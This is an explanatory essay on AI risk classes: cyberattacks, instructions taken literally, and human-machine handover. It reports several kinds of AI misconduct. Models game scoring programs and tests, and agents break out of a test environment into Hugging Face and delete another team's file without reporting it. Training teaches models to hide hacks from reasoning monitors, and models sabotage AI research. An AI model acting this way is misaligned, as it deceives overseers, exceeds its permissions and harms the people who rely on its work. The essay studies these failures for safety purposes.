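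In other ways, the tests may understate what the models can do. AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could each improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The mistake in AISI's setup cannot explain the whole jump in ability either, because a separate evaluation also found a jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI, included 226 challenges on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

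A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for this kind of ability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. Their abilities go well beyond those of the mutating malware that Dietterich described in 2014. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools.

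### Finding flaws and fixing them

The ability to find flaws is just as useful to defenders, provided that someone fixes the flaws. Anthropic has used Claude models, including Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which much of the internet depends on. One of the flaws they found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reported that it would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. The library's maintainers have patched it.

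On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard listed 37,966 possible software flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic or the firms had reported 5,087 of the listed flaws to the software's maintainers, more than half without an outside check, and the maintainers had patched only 629.

That is about 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May, when the same dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, as quoted on a mailing list of the security project Openwall (2026). But the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled over the same period, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The two dates are not perfectly comparable, because *About this dashboard* explains that Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November totals. Under the old counting method, the November backlog would look even larger.

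A backlog forms partly because patches take months to write and release. The work is also limited by how quickly people can reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a repair that does not break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Users remain exposed to a flaw until they install the patch.

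The quality of the reports is also in some doubt. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger, and a larger number that were duplicates or that Anthropic had withdrawn. VulnCheck questioned the high share of findings that Anthropic counted as real. It also cited Daniel Stenberg, who writes that only one of five flaws Mythos reported in the program curl turned out to be a genuine vulnerability. If many reports are like this, the backlog overstates the danger and wastes the time of the people who have to clear it.

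Large companies seem to cope better than volunteers. Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Mythos Preview also helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This defence needs no patch, and it is close to the one Dietterich and Horvitz had in mind, in which AI notices that something is wrong.

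Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more therefore also depends on how quickly defenders can repair flaws. Both sides can use the same models to find them, but an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to install the repair on every machine that matters. Defenders can search first, with help from the software's makers, but this advantage shrinks if they find flaws faster than they can repair them.

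### The condition for high-stakes use

Dietterich and Horvitz wanted people to be confident that AI could survive a large-scale cyberattack before AI took over high-stakes decisions. The public evidence suggests that nobody had good grounds for such confidence in language models. That confidence would require tests that can reveal a planted backdoor, and Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can miss one.

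It would also require models to keep to their rules when hostile users try to talk them out of it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported that it refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks in tests designed to defeat its safeguards, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts worked would be

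1 − 0.915ⁿ,

which passes one half at the eighth attempt. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky, so the true odds may be much better. The calculation only shows why a refusal rate that sounds high is not enough on its own.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with its "Critical" rating. The release did not in itself break the 2015 condition, which concerns what people put a model in charge of. A model that drafts letters does not have to meet the same standard as one that runs a power station. But an operator cannot easily tell from the condition whether a particular use is acceptable, because Dietterich and Horvitz did not define "high-stakes decision" or "large-scale attack", or say how much confidence is enough.

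The Zero Energy results make the condition harder to meet, even for an AI system that was trained on clean data and behaves perfectly. The system still runs on ordinary computers, and an intruder who controls them may be able to change its instructions or replace it. Its security therefore depends on how capable attackers are, which changed a great deal between April and December 2026. An operator with good reason for confidence in the spring would have needed to check again by the winter, and to have a way to operate without the AI if it failed.

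## The Sorcerer's Apprentice: systems that follow the instruction and miss the intention

An AI system that has no bugs and has not been hacked can still do harm by doing exactly what it was told. Dietterich and Horvitz named this class of risk after Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot remember the spell to stop it. He splits the broom with an axe, but both halves keep fetching water, and the house floods until the sorcerer returns and stops them.

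The apprentice did not say how much water was enough, and he could not cancel his order. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote mainly about the first problem.

### The drive to the airport

In their example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" They ask whether it would drive at 125 mph, about 200 km/h, and put everyone else on the road at risk. Suppose the airport is 20 km away. At a constant speed of v km/h, the trip takes

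T(v) = 1200/v minutes,

which is 24 minutes at 50 km/h and 6 minutes at 200 km/h. An objective that counts only time always favours the higher speed, up to whatever the engine can manage. A tester who looked for a bug would not find one, since the software correctly finds the fastest trip.

To change the car's choice, the designer has to make the objective account for expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. Driving at 200 km/h instead of 50 km/h saves 18 minutes, so the car will choose the slower speed if the extra expected harm of the faster one outweighs 18 minutes of delay. Suppose the fast drive adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing somebody. The car would then choose 50 km/h if its objective treated a death as worse than 18,000 minutes of delay, or twelve and a half days. Any reasonable designer would set the figure far higher, so even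 a crude estimate of harm rules out 200 km/h.

A crude estimate is much less use for choosing among all the speeds in between. Suppose that expected harm grows with the square of the speed and is equivalent to 2 minutes of delay at 50 km/h. The total cost is then

C(v) = 1200/v + 0.0008v².

This comes to 26 minutes at 50 km/h and 38 minutes at 200 km/h, so the reckless speed no longer scores better than the cautious one. But the total is lowest at about 91 km/h, which is fine on a motorway and dangerous on a city street. If the designer had made the weight on harm ten times smaller, the total would be lowest at about 196 km/h, close to the reckless speed. A weight ten times larger would give 42 km/h.

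The formula also leaves out red lights, the law and the passenger's carsickness. A designer can add a term for each, but only after thinking of it. The paintball robot's monitor had the same weakness, since it prevented only the damage that someone had foreseen.

### The authors' diagnosis and remedy

Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that in all of these examples people have "failed to correctly instruct" the system. They said the problem is not new and described many of the stories about out-of-control superintelligence as variations on it. In their account, the airport car and the machine that ends civilisation have the same underlying fault.

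Their remedy is that a system that deals with people should work out what those people intend rather than carry out commands literally. It should judge whether most people would consider the requested behaviour "normal" or "reasonable". It also needs the ability and the responsibility to get guidance from people, which includes knowing when to stop and "ask for directions", and it should always be open to feedback.

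They blamed the person who gives the instruction but proposed changing the machine, and the arithmetic above suggests why. Nobody can write down every consideration that bears on a drive to the airport, and human passengers never have to, because a taxi driver fills in the rest. If instructions are bound to be incomplete, the machine has to fill in some of what is missing.

The test of what is "normal" handles the airport example well, since hardly anyone thinks a passenger in a hurry wants to go 200 km/h through traffic. It works less well when the situation is abnormal. If the passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is next to the airport, most people would want the car to go faster than usual, but they would disagree about how much. In that case the machine has to ask, and someone has to decide when asking is worth the delay.

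### Misunderstanding, training and resistance

A car that races to the airport could have gone wrong in any of three ways:

- **It does not understand the intention.** The car has no information about what passengers normally mean by "as quickly as possible".
- **It understands the intention, but its training pushed it towards something else.** The car could correctly predict that the passenger would object to 200 km/h. It drives at that speed anyway, because its developers rewarded short trips.
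- **It resists correction.** The passenger tries to brake, and the car prevents it.

These failures may look the same to a passenger for the first few minutes, but they need different repairs. Anthropic similarly writes on its alignment research blog that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and acts anyway.

The 2015 remedy addresses misunderstanding. If training had rewarded the car for speed, teaching it more about its passengers would not help, because it could already predict their objection. The extra knowledge might even make it better at reassuring a nervous passenger. Dietterich and Horvitz did say that a system must always be open to feedback, which a resisting machine is not, but they did not explain how to build a system that stays open to it.

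Researchers in 2015 had good reasons to concentrate on misunderstanding. As the critic on the LessWrong forum had objected, machines then lacked common sense about what people find reasonable. A well-known failure that OpenAI described in 2016 fitted that view. An AI trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that this system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was cheating.

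Language models do have such knowledge, and they have made it possible to observe failures in which misunderstanding is not the cause.

### Cheating by models that can describe the rules

METR, a research group that tests how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own, reported findings on reward hacking in 2025. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Most of METR's examples came from o3, a 2025 OpenAI model.

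In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The scoring program compared the routine's output with a correct answer and measured how long it took. o3's code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned that instead of doing the computation. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so the routine seemed to take almost no time. In another task, o3 redefined equality so that any two results counted as a match.

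METR then asked o3 whether one of these plans adhered to the user's intention. It asked ten times, and o3 answered "no" every time.

This is close to a direct test of the 2015 remedy, since o3 could judge what the user intended, as Dietterich and Horvitz wanted a machine to do, but did not act on that judgement. Some doubt remains, because on other tasks o3 reliably answered that its shortcuts were in line with what users wanted. METR also considered that a model might treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

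METR tested whether clearer instructions would help by adding one of four sentences to a task and running o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and most runs still included a plan to cheat. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, 14 of 20 runs included such a plan. METR acknowledged that this scenario was somewhat contrived and that o3 might have behaved differently if the stakes had seemed real. People who attempted METR's tasks had a cash incentive to score well, and METR knew of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

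How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. One possible reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the program easier to get around and may have given o3 the idea of cheating.

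### How much a better instruction helps

If the fault lies in how people instruct machines, better instructions should remove it. METR's experiment suggests that they hardly help, but it covered only one model and one task. Kouremetis (2026) ran a larger test for the security company Dreadnode, reported in *Every Model Cheats*. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 attempts. With no warning against cheating, the average model passed 41.5% of the puzzles but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files.

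The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. That reduction of about three quarters supports the 2015 diagnosis. But eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and four cheated more with the added instructions than without them. Models also searched the web less and probed the testing system itself more. This is what one would expect if the instructions blocked particular ways of cheating but left the push towards a passing score in place.

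A loose instruction can also lead to cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models to carry out tasks by themselves. When he told them that he would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. These agents arguably followed his instruction literally, as the broom followed the apprentice's.

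His other results are harder to explain by the wording. Agents could see what their teammates had submitted, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents who saw it still cheated. Dietterich and Horvitz relied on feedback to correct a machine, but in these experiments the rejected submissions also showed other agents how to cheat.

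AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* suggests that misunderstanding is still a problem too. It covers cybersecurity tasks that limit what a model may attack. Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Often a model admitted the action but said it was allowed, and AISI thought that some of these answers could reflect genuine misunderstanding. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took it. The same behaviour can therefore come from different failures, even in a single set of tests.

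### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, published a comparison of current models in December 2026. The reward hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

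Such a wide range is evidence that cheating is not a fixed property of the technology. Differences between companies do not fully explain it, because Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Ability alone does not seem to explain it either, since AISI saw no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI concluded that the details of training have a large influence. If so, developers can do a great deal to reduce cheating, and some apparently have.

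A rate of 0.8% would still matter at scale. If it carried over to everyday work, a company whose agents did a thousand tasks a day could expect about eight cases of cheating among them, and would have to find them.

The tracker does not separate the possible causes. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This closely resembles the Sorcerer's Apprentice. The agent may not have realised that the file mattered, in which case it needed to ask somebody. Or it may have known and deleted the file anyway because only the free space counted towards its score, in which case telling it more about the other team would not have helped.

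METR described the cheating it saw in 2025 as relatively benign, since it was easy to spot and usually produced code that plainly did not work. A more serious incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. A high score on a test is a trivial goal, but the break-in would have been a crime if a person had done it. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, reported that the agents had been communicating and working together before the attack.

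### Why training can favour the violation

The usual explanation for this kind of cheating starts with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many tasks, a scoring process rewards some of the attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If a cheat gets a high score, training makes the model more likely to repeat it. METR's tests did not reward o3 for its score, so METR interpreted the cheating as a habit the model had learned earlier.

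Developers can try to prevent this by adding a penalty whenever a monitor catches a violation. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives in such a scheme, and some invented numbers show how they work. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a mission and loses 2 points if the monitor catches it breaking a rule. It succeeds 40% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time if it breaks them. If the monitor catches a fraction d of violations, the expected rewards are

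0.4 for keeping the rules and 0.9 − 2d for breaking them.

Breaking the rules earns more reward than following them whenever d, the share of violations that the monitor catches, is below 0.25. A monitor that catches 30% of violations is good enough at first, because breaking the rules earns only 0.3, less than following them. But if the agent becomes more skilful during training and the monitor catches only 20%, breaking the rules earns 0.5, more than following them, and further training pushes the agent towards it. A larger penalty lowers the 0.25 threshold but doesn't remove it. Baum argues that in this situation more training can make a system less safe.

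Dietterich and Horvitz wanted a machine to treat an instruction as evidence about what people intend. Baum argues that this kind of training can instead favour treating safety rules as obstacles. He adds that a model may learn to respect the rules only in settings that resemble safety training, so it could explain a rule correctly when asked and still break it in the middle of a task. His argument concerns what the incentives favour, and experiments are needed to show how far a given model learns to behave this way.

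Google reported relevant evidence in October 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally acted on this reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted figures from Google's full account, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.

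The model's reasoning omitted 11.2% of its hacks at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. A monitor that relied on the reasoning alone would have missed these hacks. If the total number of hacks rose by 26%, as the telltale features did, the number of omitted hacks roughly quadrupled.

This was a small run that did not produce any model Google released, and the 26% is an indirect measure. The penalty may not have caused the extra hacking, because training for a score can increase hacking by itself, but there is no sign that the penalty reduced it. There is better evidence that the penalty reduced mentions of hacking, because they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run once the scoring process could no longer see the reasoning.

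METR had warned about this in 2025 and suggested another use for a monitor. When the monitor catches a cheat, developers can fix the flaw in the scoring program that allowed it without punishing the model, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating. In a sense, Dietterich and Horvitz recommended the same thing, because the scoring program is the instruction that people got wrong.

The truth of their first claim therefore depends on what counts as an instruction. If an instruction is only the words that a user types, the claim is false for the task on which o3's output stated ten times that the user would object. If it also includes everything that developers reward in training, the claim is defensible, since people did write scoring programs that cheating could satisfy. But their remedy would then not address the problem, because understanding the user's words better does not correct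 a fault in the scoring.

### Whether superintelligence changes the problem

The forum critic was too pessimistic about common sense, because models can now often predict what a user would consider reasonable. The critic also complained that Dietterich and Horvitz had not asked whether superintelligence makes control qualitatively harder, and that complaint has held up better.

The airport car also shows how a bad objective could become harder to correct as a system becomes more capable. If the passenger can make the car slow to 50 km/h at the start of the trip, the journey takes 24 minutes instead of 6. Under an objective that counts only time, preventing the passenger from braking is therefore worth 18 minutes. In an ordinary car this makes no difference, because the driving software has no way to disable the passenger's brake and does not search for one. A far more capable system might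 find a way, even with the same objective and no hostility to passengers. It would have more actions to choose from, and some of them would remove the means by which people normally discover and repair a bad objective, so people might be unable to correct any serious mistake after the first.

Dietterich and Horvitz can reasonably reply that people want to be able to stop their machines, so a machine that blocks the brake has also missed an intention. An objective that penalised interfering with the brake by more than 18 minutes would make the interference pointless. Resistance would then be another result of faulty instruction, as they said, and greater intelligence should help a machine recognise that people want to stay in charge. They also wrote "many", not "all", and their call for research on loss of control covers any scenario their diagnosis misses.

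The reply explains well where the fault would lie, but it is a weaker reason to think that the familiar remedy will work. A designer who forbids the car to touch the brake would also have to foresee that it could show a false speed on the dashboard so that the passenger never wants to brake. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 also counts against relying on the machine's intelligence to make up for what the instructions leave out. Models by then understood people's intentions much better than the machines of 2015 did, but some of them still cheated in most of their runs.

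The evidence that models work against the people in charge of them is weaker than the evidence that they cheat. Anthropic reports transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. Disrupting assigned work is different from preventing people from retraining a model or switching it off. Anthropic's researchers were also in a better position than the apprentice because they could still read the transcripts.

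## Shared autonomy: passing control between people and machines

The fourth class of risk in Dietterich and Horvitz's October article arises because control sometimes has to pass quickly from a machine to a person. They wrote that a person who has not been paying very close attention will not understand the situation well enough to make good decisions. The passengers in the airport car, for example, can use the brake only if somebody notices in time that the car is going too fast, and people who have had nothing to do for an hour are bad at noticing. The January statement had also described this problem, but not as a named risk.

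Dietterich and Horvitz wanted people and machines to work together more, even though such teamwork carries this risk. Players of the online game Foldit had worked with computers to find the structure of a viral protein in three weeks, which neither could have done alone. But Foldit players could leave a puzzle and come back to it, while a pilot or driver may have only seconds to take over. The proposed remedy was for the machine to predict when it will need a person and to supply the information the person lacks.

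### China Airlines flight 006

The accident that Horvitz cited in his memo happened on 19 February 1985. A China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet, northwest of San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost power. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the next few minutes from the flight recorder.

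With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to swing and roll to the right. Pilots counter this mainly with the rudder, which the 747's autopilot could not move. The autopilot turned the control wheel to the left instead, and turned it further as the aircraft slowed. At 10:13:43 the wheel reached about 23 degrees, the most the autopilot could apply, and the aircraft began to roll to the right.

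The captain, who had about 15,500 hours of flying experience, was concentrating on the falling airspeed. At about 10:14:50 he switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster. By then the aircraft had banked 64 degrees to the right. It rolled onto its back and dived into cloud, where he became disoriented and could not make sense of his instruments. He regained control at about 9,500 feet, once he was out of the cloud and could see the horizon. The dive tore off parts of the tail and seriously injured two people.

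The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine, his failure to monitor the instruments and his over-reliance on the autopilot, which he had left on for 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the trouble began. He had been trained to correct with the rudder and disengage the autopilot. If he had been flying by hand, he would probably have noticed how much correction the aircraft needed. The autopilot masked this by making the correction itself until it could correct no further.

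Dietterich and Horvitz's remedy would have suited this case well. A warning when the autopilot reached its limit, 67 seconds before the captain switched it off, would have told him what he most needed to know. The warning would not have required AI, because the limit was a fixed wheel angle and the aircraft was already measuring that angle. He might still have missed it, since he overlooked the instrument that showed the bank, right beside the airspeed indicator he was watching.

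### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline for the car and the employee.

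| Seconds before impact | Software | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the label repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up at the road |
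| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer left |

The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded its record of the woman's movements whenever it changed her label, so it treated her as a new object each time and could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If a crash was still unavoidable after the pause, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

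The supervisor's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of the people in its cars, the pedestrian's actions, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Uber had filmed its supervisors but rarely reviewed the videos, and about five months before the crash it had stopped putting a second person in each car.

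The handover would have failed with almost anyone, so her inattention does not excuse it. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.6 metres away. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software detected the emergency, would also have been too late to stop the car, because stopping from 44 mph took 2.1 seconds even with the hardest possible braking. To be useful, the alert had to come earlier, while the software's classification of the object was still uncertain. The changing labels were a sign of trouble, but Uber had not designed the software to treat them as one.

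Dietterich had identified this difficulty in 2014, when he told GiveWell that the main challenge with machines that consult people about difficult decisions is ensuring that they can tell which decisions are difficult. The autopilot on flight 006 had reached a limit that engineers could specify in advance, but the software in Tempe was wrong about what was in front of it, and a mistake that a system does not detect cannot prompt it to request help.

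### Why better machines get worse supervision

The supervisor had completed the same test route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system closely because it rarely fails. Researchers have found such complacency in air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial plants. Because people detect failures less well when failures are rare, making a machine more reliable can make its supervisor more likely to miss a failure when one occurs.

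Making a car more reliable prevents fewer accidents if its human supervisor becomes less attentive, as can happen when mistakes are rare. Suppose that a car makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000 and its supervisor misses 10% of the mistakes, so one trip in 10,000 ends in an accident. If engineers make the car ten times more reliable but the supervisor relaxes and misses 80% of the mistakes, the accident rate falls by only a fifth, to 0.8 in 10,000.

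### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking and waiting

Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, had already given a precise rule for when a machine should act on its own. He illustrated the rule with LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. The October article cites the paper for the more general idea that people and computers have complementary talents.

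LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted to open the calendar or make an appointment. It could then make one of two errors. Let C be the loss if it acts when the user does not want it to, and B the loss if it fails to act when the user does. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)C, and waiting has an expected loss of pB. LookOut should therefore act when

p > C/(B + C).

Suppose that closing an unwanted calendar takes the user 10 seconds and opening a wanted one by hand takes 30. The threshold is 10/40, so LookOut should open the calendar if the probability that the user wants it is above 25%. If the user is concentrating on something else and loses 90 seconds to the interruption, the threshold rises to 90/120, or 75%.

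LookOut could also ask the user. If a question takes 5 seconds of the user's time whatever the answer, then with the original numbers LookOut should wait when p is below about 17%, ask when it is between 17% and 50%, and act when it is above 50%. If a question takes more than 7.5 seconds, asking is not the best choice at any value of p.

This rule gives different results for an email program and a car. If LookOut's user did not answer, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, and nothing bad happened. A car keeps moving while it waits for an answer. The risk of asking therefore includes hitting something before the driver understands the question, which usually rules out asking in an emergency.

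The rule also suggests that Uber's car should have braked on slight evidence. If failing to brake for a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability that a person is ahead exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Needless braking is dangerous too, since a car behind may not stop in time, but it would have to be very common to outweigh a death.

But the rule depends on a good estimate of p. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software did not predict a collision that required emergency braking. A lower threshold would have helped only if the software had also raised its estimate of danger to reflect its uncertainty about the object.

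### How long people take to resume control

Many experiments measure how quickly drivers can take over from an automated car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. They defined take-over time as the time from a request or hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

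The results vary widely. Drivers took 0.87 seconds on average in one experiment, where they had to brake for a bright red stop sign, and 19.8 seconds in another, where they saw a 60-second countdown. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, found a mean of 2.96 seconds across 25 studies. A car at 120 km/h covers about 99 metres in that time. The slowest average in the review was 15 seconds, in which the same car would cover half a kilometre.

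Drivers given more time to take control tend to take longer, so a driver who responds slowly may have been able to respond faster. More worryingly, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer when they were holding a device or looking away from the road, as people are likely to do in a car that drives itself. Drivers responded faster when alerted by a sound or vibration than when they got a purely visual request or none at all. They were also faster if they had already been through a take-over in the experiment, but on a real road they may drive for months before their first emergency.

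Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most. Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers can take much longer than the mean and that collisions are outliers. They added that the meta-analysis measured how soon drivers took over, not how well. The captain of flight 006 took control as soon as he switched off the autopilot, without knowing how steeply his aircraft had banked.

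Data from real roads suggest that danger often continues to grow after the driver takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars that steer and control their speed under constant supervision. In 2,031 of these, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5% of those cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

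This shows that a driver's first movement is a poor marker of when the danger has passed, and the simulator studies stop timing at that movement. It does not prove that the handovers made the situations more dangerous, because the gap was already closing and might have shrunk further if the system had stayed on.

### People who check the work of AI agents

AI agents that write code or handle files usually leave more time for a decision than a car does. Their supervisors can read a proposed action before approving it, so the main difficulty is staying attentive rather than reacting quickly. Gray Swan measured a 0.8% cheating rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, a person checking its work would see about 124 honest runs for each dishonest one. Research on complacency gives good reason to expect that the person will miss some of the dishonest runs, but it comes mostly from other kinds of work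 and doesn't show how many.

Asking for approval at every step is therefore a weak safeguard, because nearly all the requests will be harmless and people may learn to approve them without reading. Horvitz's reasoning suggests that an agent should decide whether to ask based on what is at stake. In the case of the agent that deleted another team's file to free up space, suppose that answering a question takes a minute and losing the file would set the team back a day's work, or 480 minutes. The agent should then ask whenever the chance that someone needs the file is above 1 in 480. It doesn't need to ask before deleting a temporary file it created.

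The person also has to answer correctly. When the Waymo car in Austin stopped and sent a remote worker a question about the school bus, the worker's wrong answer made the outcome worse than if the car had stayed where it was. Arguments about AI catastrophe that rely on people stepping in depend on those people having good judgement as well as access to a switch.

### Predicting the handover or removing it

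The remedy that Dietterich and Horvitz proposed has some support. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, linked alerts to 64.7% shorter take-over times. Displays that project information into the driver's view of the road had a smaller effect, at 14.8%.

Wang and Zhou also found a signal that might help a car predict when its driver will take over. They fitted a simple model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to simulate one second of driving while the automated system was still in control. When the car closed in on the vehicle ahead more sharply than the simulated driver would have, the real driver was more likely to take over soon afterwards. A car could make this comparison continuously and alert the driver when the difference grew, but the researchers found only an association and did not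 test a warning system.

A prediction also has to come early enough for the driver to take over. Two reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise suggest that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds, and that 10 seems adequate. At 120 km/h, a car travels 233 metres in 7 seconds and 333 metres in 10. The long-range radar on Uber's test car reached 180 metres, which a car at that speed covers in 5.4 seconds. A car can warn the driver well in advance about the end of a motorway or mapped roadworks, but with that radar it could give at most 5.4 seconds' notice of a stationary obstacle at that speed.

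The alternative is for the machine to handle the emergency itself. The Volvo in Tempe came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during tests, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming the driver did not respond. According to the NTSB, the factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British laboratory, Thatcham Research, also tested a standard Volvo on a closed course, using a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

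In emergencies that leave only a second or two to react, this is much better than calling on a person. It works because hard braking is nearly always a reasonable response to an obstacle in the road, so the machine does not need to understand much. Waymo's cars have nobody in the driver's seat. This removes the risk of an inattentive driver, but the cars can still make errors, such as driving into floodwater. People are also still involved, as the remote worker's mistake shows.

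It is usually better for a car to brake first and ask for help once it has stopped. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and its crew can sometimes do what the automation cannot. The same engine on the 747 had lost thrust on two flights in the days before the accident, and both times the crew descended, restarted it and carried on. For aircraft, it is therefore better to keep the pilots involved and warn them well before the autopilot reaches the limit of its control.

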